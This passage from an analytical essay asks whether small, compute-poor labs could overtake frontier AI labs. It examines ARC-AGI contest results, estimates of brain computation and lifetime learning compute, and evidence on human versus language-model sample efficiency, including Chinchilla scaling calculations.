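| TRM | 2025 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% |
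| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

TRM beat Gemini 2.5 Pro but was never the best system, because Grok 4 already scored higher. The tiny models' scores in the table are also inflated because they come from public puzzles. HRM scored 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the small model's brain-inspired design contributed little to its strong performance. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM. Repeated revision mattered much more, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.

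HRM's score also depended on training on the example grids from the test puzzles, though not on the answers it had to produce. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from its training, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. Unlike a chatbot, HRM can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples.

These experiments were on HRM, and TRM might depend more on its design. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku tests, training through the full cycle of revisions rather than only its last steps raised accuracy from 56.5 to 87.4 percent. But later work makes TRM's architecture look less important too. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the draft and the notes in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* and beat TRM by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched TRM's score with a small ordinary transformer after an hour and a half on a gaming card.

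The best small teams now start from large models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 ARC Prize contest drew 1,455 teams and that the winner scored 24 percent on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In 2026, four teams passed 85 percent and the winner reached 91.25 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI contest entry that scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard using four modest L4 chips for twelve hours. The entry ran a compressed version of an Alibaba model with 176 billion parameters inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Frieder's team made improvements, but Alibaba had paid to train the model.

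On ARC-AGI-3, which tests players on games without instructions, a specialist team can even look better than a leading lab. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent for that model with ARC Prize's standard software, although on different games. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, the listed scores are 99.95 percent for GPT-6 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2. A clever setup can therefore raise the score on one test a great deal, but rich labs can build one too.

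### Whether a small team ever held the lead

None of these teams ever had the most capable general-purpose AI system. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests, but months after OpenAI had previewed o1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first at front-end coding but trailed in other areas.

The closest precedent comes from image recognition. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming graphics cards for about a week and entered it in the ImageNet contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Most of their rivals relied on hand-designed methods for describing images. Google had far more compute, and had recently trained a neural network on 16,000 processor cores.

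This is the kind of victory Byrnes has in mind, in which a small team wins by rejecting the established approach. But in 2012 no company was spending billions of dollars to improve the method that the Toronto team overturned. The team also didn't stay ahead as an independent group for long. Google bought the researchers' start-up in 2013, and competitors were soon training similar networks.

The more recent advances fall far short of the private tenfold advantage in broad capability that a team would need to overtake a leading lab. Muon's gain is somewhere between 1.1x and 2x, and GRPO and DPO mainly simplify a stage of training. MLA's 57-fold saving is in stored memory, not training compute.

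The inventors published almost immediately, so they had hardly any private advantage to lose. Researchers publish to get credit, start-ups publish to attract employees, and ARC Prize requires winning entries to be open source. These cases therefore show that small teams can discover useful methods, but not how long a team could have stayed ahead by keeping a large discovery secret.

### How the record misleads

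Secrecy at the large labs makes small teams look more inventive than they are. Suppose rich labs make 80 advances and publish 8 of them, while poor labs make 20 and publish them all. Anyone reading the papers would see 28 advances and credit poor labs with 71 percent of them, although their true share is 20 percent. OpenAI or Google may have been using something like multi-head latent attention (MLA) before DeepSeek published it, and outsiders would have no way to know.

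The fame of an impressive model distorts the record in the opposite direction. Hampton describes a Chinese lab that was developing techniques similar to those behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, around the time Sora appeared. The lab lacked the compute to make videos longer than a few seconds. OpenAI got the attention, though the other lab may have had much the same idea.

A project can also be compute-poor when the company behind it is not. Jolicoeur-Martineau developed TRM at a Samsung lab in Montreal, with computing resources from Canadian research organizations. Samsung is a very rich company, but the work needed only four chips. The transformer came from a similarly small experiment inside Google. These cases are good evidence that discoveries can take little compute, but weaker evidence that independent start-ups will make them.

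Failed attempts are the hardest to trace. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician joining the Flatiron Institute, told the Simons Foundation that the many papers proposing replacements for Adam had formed a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Many of those papers claimed speedups of 1.4x to 2x, but in Ma's tests much of the apparent gain disappeared once the older optimizer was tuned equally carefully, which helps explain why the replacements went unused.

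A contestant in the nanoGPT race, varunneal, quotes Jordan as concluding that publishing good-looking results has no relationship to whether an optimizer works, and as saying, "I only trust speedruns." A public race makes exaggeration harder because anyone can rerun the winning program, but it still leaves most failures unrecorded. Jolicoeur-Martineau took the unusual step of listing ideas that hadn't worked, including adding mixture of experts to TRM, which made its results much worse.

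The 2025 ARC Prize is a rare case in which the number of attempts is known. The 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, yet the fifth-best team scored only 6.5 percent. Such a contest can produce a strong winner even when nearly every team fails. A leading lab worried about being overtaken therefore has to consider the best entrant, even though an investor choosing one start-up faces the odds of a typical one.

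## How much computation the brain's learning takes

None of those small teams found an advance close to the 1,000x that Byrnes expects from a brain-like algorithm. Checking that figure requires estimating how many FLOP it would take to match what the brain does, and the estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Four ways to estimate it

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wanted to know how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, which may be far more than the minimum. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this to planning a bridge when the only one you know of contains 100,000 bricks. That many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

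Carlsmith puts the most weight on an estimate that counts signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The computation needed to determine when each neuron fires fits in the same range. The computation needed for learning probably does too, though he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

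Carlsmith also scales up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already partly do. An image classifier that looks at ten pictures a second needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Suppose that matching human vision at this task would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, which itself has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He calls these inputs "very made-up". He also scales up from the retina, but the result depends heavily on whether the retina only detects edges and motion or does something more complicated.

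The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on 20 watts, roughly what a brain uses, could do only about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The brain probably does far less. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel points out that most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, uses energy without computing anything. The limit isn't certain, though, because the brain need not use operations that resemble FLOP.

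The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information, then assumes their computing power is proportional to that speed. Carlsmith reports two such estimates but did not check them.

| Method | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals across synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
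| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | 10¹⁴ or less in one estimate, 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ in the other |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is needed at under 10 percent.

### From one second to a lifetime

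Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this figure to help predict when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. She takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time a person needs to reach peak productivity:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The leading labs don't publish the size of their training runs, so their side of the comparison is also an estimate. Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 in 2024 was 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If frontier runs have since grown fourfold a year, as OpenAI's computing power did in 2024 and 2025, they now take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As a rough ceiling, Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40 percent of full speed. A plausible round figure for late 2026 is therefore 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1,000 times the brain's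 lifetime figure.

Karpathy's $73 training run used H100s at about $3 an hour each. At that price, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost roughly $800,000 if the chips ran at full speed, and two or three times that in practice. The table shows how much the result depends on the estimate of the brain's speed.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in a lifetime of learning | Rental cost at full speed | Frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with a lifetime |
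|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $8,000 | 100,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $800,000 | 1,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $80 million | 10 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | $800 million | The same |
| 10²⁰ | 10²⁹ | $80 billion | A hundredth as much |

With the billion dollars it raised in October, Flapping Airplanes could rent enough computing power for over a thousand human lifetimes of learning if the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a dozen at 10¹⁷, and one at 10¹⁸. At 10¹⁸, a method that matched the brain's efficiency would save the leading labs nothing, and a small lab could barely afford to try it.

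A frontier model learns far more facts and languages than any person does, so even a 1,000x gap in compute wouldn't mean that the brain's algorithm is 1,000 times better. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that just the brain's language areas use about 10²² FLOP over a lifetime. OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, only 30 times as much, to train its 2020 model GPT-3.

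### One gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gives a 75 percent chance that a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes researchers have already had about three years to make the method efficient. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he extends the guess to training such an AI from scratch.

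Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but thinks that 10¹⁴ synapses is a better estimate than 10¹⁵ and that one FLOP per signal is enough. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ the card can do.

He would then cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, because simulating each neuron is an inefficient way to run whatever algorithm the neurons carry out. He compares this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Perfect emulation needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but rougher emulators played the same games on the 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s.

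Memory could still be a problem. If every synapse needed its own stored number, a brain would take up many terabytes, but the card has only 24 gigabytes. Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less. He guesses that a compressed GPT-3 would take 100 gigabytes and contain 100 times as much general knowledge as a person, so a person's general knowledge would take about 1 gigabyte. If that knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second.

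In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. An AI that needed the full 100 gigabytes would no longer fit on the card, though Byrnes says his overall view hasn't changed.

A commenter also objects that graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers, whereas each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others. The commenter estimates that running a brain-sized network would take about 100 cards, because one card can't fetch the connections from memory fast enough. Byrnes replies that the amount of useful information matters more than the number of synapses, but nobody can settle the disagreement without knowing the algorithm.

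The claim about training requires a further assumption beyond the claim about running, because a card that only matches the brain's speed would take as long to learn as a person does. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²³ FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 about 38 years. Byrnes's extra factor of 100 would reduce that to about 140 days. Training on one card in a reasonable time therefore depends on this factor, which he says he is stating "without justification".

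This hardly matters for a compute-poor lab, because renting 10²³ FLOP costs about $80,000 if the lab can split the training across many chips. The doubt Byrnes ranks first is more serious for such a lab. Researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and compensate with scale, which would again favor labs with big clusters.

### What an efficient brain would mean

The engineer Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the physical limits for a machine of its kind. His argument is mainly about energy. Moving information along a wire takes energy, and the brain avoids much of this by storing memories in the same synapses that do the computing. A graphics chip has to fetch its numbers from separate memory, and Cannell calculates that fetching them for a brain-sized network 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts.

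*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics. But even if he is right, a lab can pay for more electricity. Byrnes calculates that a computer using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour to run.

*Brain Efficiency* doesn't directly address software efficiency, which matters far more to a lab looking for a better algorithm, but Cannell discusses it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He argues that evolution found similar solutions in several distant branches of the animal kingdom, and that AI researchers have since rediscovered them as neural networks. He therefore thinks a sudden software improvement of many orders of magnitude is unlikely.

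This is a reasonable argument against an AI quickly becoming vastly more efficient than a brain. It is a weaker argument against a small lab matching the brain's efficiency, because the brain could be close to the best possible design while today's training methods are still far behind it.

Cannell estimated in 2023 that training a human-level AI on graphics chips would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and that GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵. Frontier training runs have since gone well past that range. At $3 an hour for an H100, a run in Cannell's range would cost between $800,000 and $80 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that if someone learned to train so efficiently, so by his estimate the cost of compute wouldn't protect the rich labs' lead.

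### Counting evolution

The lifetime figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby is born with. Cotra's *evolution anchor* includes them by counting the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The total is around 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁴ times a frontier training run.

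*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a proposal to include the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which could raise the total to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, or to 10⁶⁰ if the simulation included every molecule. Another criticism would raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude because evolution may have been lucky on Earth, and no one would exist to make the estimate on planets where it was unlucky. Marius Hobbhahn, on the other hand, argues that the anchor deserves less weight because evolution searches so inefficiently.

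A lab that already knew how the brain learns would not have to repeat evolution, so the lifetime figure is the right one to compare with a training run. Evolution's computation is closer to the computation needed for the research that finds the learning method. Human researchers can search far more cleverly than random mutation, and they have working brains to study, so they should need much less than 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nobody knows how much less, and a small lab that could easily pay for the final training run might still be unable to afford the search.

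Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent and the lifetime anchor 5 percent. She also raises the lifetime anchor from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²⁷, because the methods of 2020 were probably less efficient than a brain, and then to 10²⁸, because labs had already come close to the lower figures without producing transformative AI.

Labs have probably passed that level too. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, finds that algorithms have improved about threefold a year, rather than the roughly 30 percent she expected. After six years at that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is equivalent to one of about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 70 times her adjusted lifetime anchor. AI hasn't yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is what she meant by transformative, although a technology's effects can take years to appear. This is some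 evidence that language models learn much less efficiently than people, but it doesn't show whether another method could do better.

The estimate also shows that compute has not been the main obstacle to building something brain-like. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022, and DeepSeek-V3 took slightly more in 2024. Both exceed Carlsmith's central estimate of about 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime, yet neither model learned the way a person does. Carlsmith warned in 2020 that creating the right software could be extremely difficult even with computers powerful enough to run it. If his central estimate is right, the brain shows that some method can learn with that much compute. It doesn't show that anyone will find the method soon, because the calculation takes the brain's way of learning as given.

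## How much less data people need, and why

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading labs train their models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, although at 10 trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold.

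Patel sees similar gaps outside language. People can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't taught robots to do complex, open-ended work. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 previous years of physical experience.

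That range may be too high for Waymo. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. The writer Samuel Knoche puts the distance driven at about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla's. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have had about 70 times as much experience as the teenager, and Tesla's about 3,600 times as much. (Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, and neither company necessarily uses every mile its cars record.)

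Researchers call a learner *sample-efficient* if it needs little data or experience to reach a given level of skill. People may be sample-efficient because the brain has a better learning algorithm, as the founders of Flapping Airplanes hope, in which case a small lab might find a similar one. But if people's advantage comes from something else, such as years of relevant experience, there may be much less for the lab to find.

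### What people know before they start

Knoche argued in 2026 that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A network usually starts from random settings, whereas a teenager in a driving lesson already knows what a road is, how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Statisticians call these expectations a prior. A learner with a good prior has fewer possibilities to rule out, so it needs fewer examples.

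In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much people rely on such expectations by hiding different cues in a simple platform game. In one version, plain blocks replaced the recognizable objects, so players couldn't tell a key from a monster. In others, extra blocks cluttered the screen, or a textured background hid which surfaces would hold the player up. Another version turned the game on its side.

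People finished the original game in about two minutes. When the researchers hid all the main cues about objects at once, people took more than 20 minutes. Their exploration became almost random, and many resorted to memorizing moves. Most of the changes to the game made little difference to a learning program that played a smaller version of it, because the program had never used those cues.

A tenfold slowdown is much smaller than a million-fold gap, but it understates how much prior knowledge helps. Even in the hardest version, players still knew that objects don't vanish when nobody is looking and that pressing a key probably moves something, and no experimenter can remove that knowledge from an adult. So the experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but not what share of the gap it explains.

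Some programs learn well from little experience even without such knowledge. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes one that learns to predict how a game will respond to its moves, uses those predictions to plan, and repeatedly learns from its past games. In a standard test, it learned each of 26 Atari games from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. Its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score.

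The program's results varied widely around that average. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. It scored about 62,000 at Asterix, where the human scored 8,500, but only 100 at Private Eye, where the human scored about 70,000. Private Eye requires long exploration with few rewards, so it helps to have some idea of what a detective might look for.

Byrnes thinks imagined experience should count as well as real experience. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If a later version learned the rules from only 100 real games and simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important. People mostly stop paying attention to the outside world while replaying a memory, so mental practice takes up part of a lifetime instead of adding to it.

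Byrnes also says the driving comparison can be made fair. If self-driving systems lacked only years of general experience, a company could let a known algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, then give it 30 hours of driving. That would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so he takes the fact that nobody has managed it as evidence that no known algorithm can learn to drive this way.

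Knoche answers that the resulting model wouldn't fit in a car. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed parameters, whereas a brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Knoche gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That model would need more than 1,000 times the car's memory, but a company could test the prediction in a data center without putting the model in a car.

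### Eyes, ears and genes

A child also learns from far more than words. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in the waking hours of the first 12 years. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each token carries four bits. By this measure, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

Patel also counts the senses but puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is still far less than a language model gets. The two estimates differ because nobody knows how to convert sight into tokens. A total of 100 billion would be about 260 tokens per waking second, while Knoche's figure, at four bits a token, is 3 million per second. Most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, so Knoche's figure surely overstates how much there is to learn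 from sight, but it is hard to say by how much.

People born blind or deaf provide a better test. Patel points out that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the volume of sensory data people take in can't be what makes them smart. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar argument but notes that deaf and blind people can do much worse on language tasks.

This is strong evidence that people don't need the huge stream of visual data. It is weaker evidence that words alone are enough, because a blind child still touches things, moves around and feels the results. Byrnes guesses that sight and hearing supply more than 99.5 percent of the data reaching the brain. At exactly 99.5 percent, a deafblind child would get about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by age 12 on Knoche's figures. That is about a thirteenth of the information in the model's text, which is far more than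 a millionth.

Children also choose much of their own experience, by exploring or asking questions, whereas a model learns from whatever text its developers supply. In theory, a learner that asked the right questions could need vastly less data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* accepts this but argues that it probably doesn't explain the gap between children and models, because what children choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

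Evolution is another possible source of knowledge. Patel objects that the human genome is far too small to hold a trained model's parameters, which take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning, including the goals that guide it.

The genome is too small to hold a large store of detailed knowledge, but it could still encode a very useful prior, since a short rule can save a learner a great deal of data. An inborn interest in faces or in anything surprising might take little space to specify, and it would direct a child's attention for years. Knoche notes that curiosity rewards have helped programs learn games in which points are rare. A small lab could copy such rules cheaply if it knew what they were.

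### Learning one more skill

Patel's best argument avoids most of these problems by comparing an educated person with a model that has finished its main training. Someone who can program doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Patel says that for each new skill labs want a model to have, they hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules. The model may then attempt a single practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might attempt it once or twice.

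Knoche replies that trained models often do learn quickly. A model can pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. It can do this without changing its parameters because the example or manual stays in its input.

A model can learn a new task from a manual when the task recombines things it already knows. Labs buy expensive examples to teach skills such as drafting a merger document to a professional standard, where the model has to get many small judgments right. They may buy more examples than they need, because they can spread the cost over millions of users. Even so, a person who joins a law firm learns from far fewer examples, and neither the visual data people take in nor what they inherit from evolution easily explains the difference.

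Patel connects this to the short lag between leaders and followers. If progress comes mainly from data, followers can copy it by training on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. Secret training tricks would be harder to copy this way. A more sample-efficient follower would need fewer outputs, so its distillation would be harder to detect.

### Would a big enough model need less data?

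Brains are also larger than models, if one synapse counts as one parameter. Knoche compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumored 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a 15-fold difference. Larger models generally learn more from the same text, so the difference in size could explain part of why people need less data.

The full version of the Chinchilla scaling law separates the effects of size and data:

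$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data.

Training compute is proportional to N × D. A developer who has divided it as well as possible can't gain by making the model slightly bigger and the training set slightly smaller, or the reverse. That is true when

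$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}$$

so the error from size is b/a times the error from data. Now make the model infinitely large. The error from size disappears, and the developer can use less data until the error from data has grown enough to replace it. If D′ is the new amount of data,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \frac{B}{D^b}\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

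The original Chinchilla constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give a saving of about 8.5x. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected constants, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give about 7x. Patel rounds the answer to 10.

So an infinitely large model trained on 200 million words could only match an ordinary model trained on about 1.7 billion. Increasing model size would reduce a million-fold gap to about 120,000-fold. The table uses the original constants to show the effect for finite models.

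| Model size, compared with the compute-optimal model | Saving in data at the same loss | Training compute, compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.8x | 1.1x |
| 15x | 4.2x | 3.6x |
| 100x | 6.0x | 17x |
| 1,000x | 7.3x | 137x |
| Infinite | 8.5x | Infinite |

Doubling the model's size reduces the data it needs by almost half and takes only 13 percent more compute. Beyond that, the compute needed rises quickly. A model 15 times as large, which is Knoche's estimate for the brain, would need about a quarter of the data but nearly four times as much compute.

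The calculation assumes that the developer starts from the best balance between model size and data, but many don't. Small models cost less to run, so developers often train them on far more text than is optimal under the scaling law. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with an optimum of around 20. An infinitely large model could match it with between 80 and 170 times less data, depending on the constants used. Part of the gap therefore exists because developers chose to train on more data to save money later.

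The formula also treats size and data as independent, which is not quite right. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted hundreds of training runs with a version in which the two interact:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

This reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3, but it still doesn't support the idea that size explains the gap. The power k applies to the whole bracket, so the same derivation works with α and β in place of a and b. The fitted values of α and β give a saving of 2.6x to 8.6x.

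A more serious problem is that the calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments. A brain with 150 trillion synapses that hears 200 million words has one word for every 750,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues had five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the formula fitted them badly. Those models did worse than it predicted, so very oversized models may save even less data than the table suggests.

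The constants describe transformers that read text and learn by gradient descent, so the calculation doesn't apply to a different learning algorithm. Patel concludes from it that people must be on a different curve. That seems right, although either a better prior or a better algorithm could put them there.

### What researchers have achieved with limited text

Until recently, labs had little reason to use data sparingly, because new text was nearly free. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, say that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute labs use for pretraining grows fourfold. They asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens, which happens to be about Patel's figure for a human childhood.

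When training text is scarce, developers usually repeat it and enlarge the model. Past a certain point, both made the results worse because the model began memorizing the text. Kim and colleagues prevented this by increasing weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters toward zero. The best setting was about 30 times the standard one. Results then kept improving as models grew, toward a limit that the ordinary recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to reach.

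Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the ordinary recipe trained on 3.75 times the data. The projected limit, with infinitely many infinitely large models, was 5.17 times. Each of the five was 140 times the size that the Chinchilla law recommends for so little text, so this method saves data by using far more compute. A single small model trained on the outputs of eight models kept 83 percent of their advantage and takes less compute to run.

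In mathematics the gain looked larger. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and eight such models combined averaged 40.6 percent on three tests. One model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. They count this as a 17.5x improvement in data efficiency. But almost 4 points of the 10-point gain from the 4 billion tokens came from processing the text in smaller batches, which takes no extra computation. The original recipe may have been poorly tuned for a small amount of text.

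*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write extra training text. The researchers searched a collection for pairs of related documents and trained the model to produce one from the other. Given a real guide to San Diego's coffeehouses, for example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines. The researchers then trained a new model on the real and generated documents together.

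In the smaller experiment, the team had 10 billion real tokens and produced 75 billion synthetic ones. A model trained on both answered 50.0 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 47.7 percent for one trained on only the real text, repeated 20 times. A model trained on 20 times as much real text got 53.2 percent, so the method delivered 42 percent of the benefit of the extra text. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the amount of real text doubles, that gain is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much real text. In a larger experiment, the method delivered 48 percent of the benefit.

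Yang and colleagues trained each final model on the same number of tokens, but this comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the new documents. Generating 75 billion tokens with their 3-billion-parameter model takes about an eighth as much compute as the final training run. That model must also be trained first, so a lab starting from nothing could use more than twice the compute of the final run alone.

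Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found a way to save both data and compute. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to a rule about its neighbors. The researchers generated grids with thousands of random rules and trained a language model to predict what each grid would do next, which required inferring the hidden rule from the grid's earlier states. They then trained the model on ordinary text.

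The grids contain no language, yet models first trained on 164 million tokens of them reached the same level on text 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, even counting the grid training. The benefit was larger than that of first training on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of it came from the attention layers, which suggests that the models had learned a general tendency to look for patterns. This tendency resembles a prior in Knoche's sense, and it took very little training to instill.

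The gain is still modest, and how it changes with model size is unclear. On one collection of text, the improvement grew from 4 percent at 1.6 billion parameters to 6 percent at 3 billion. On another, it fell from 8.6 percent at 400 million parameters to 5.8 percent at 3 billion. On school mathematics problems, a 1.6-billion-parameter model improved only from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

The BabyLM contest tests many such ideas at once. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report that on the contest's own tests, the winners of the first contest beat models trained on trillions of words. Those tests focus on grammar and basic understanding, so the result doesn't mean that the winners could hold a conversation.

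*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models trained on so little text still don't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. A study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* found that such models are also worse than children at working out what a speaker means. Many entrants tried giving their models easy text first, as one might with a child, but new architectures and training objectives worked better.

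Small teams can afford to enter this contest, but compute still helped. In 2024, entrants who made more passes through the training text got better results, which favored groups with more chips. The organizers responded by limiting everyone to ten passes, and *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) keeps a similar limit.

### Who would benefit from needing less data

So far, researchers have mostly improved sample efficiency by using more compute, through bigger models, repeated passes over the same data, planning or synthetic text. Knoche expects this to continue once the easy improvements run out, and doubts that anyone will train a human-level AI with less than 1,000 times the compute of the best gaming graphics card.

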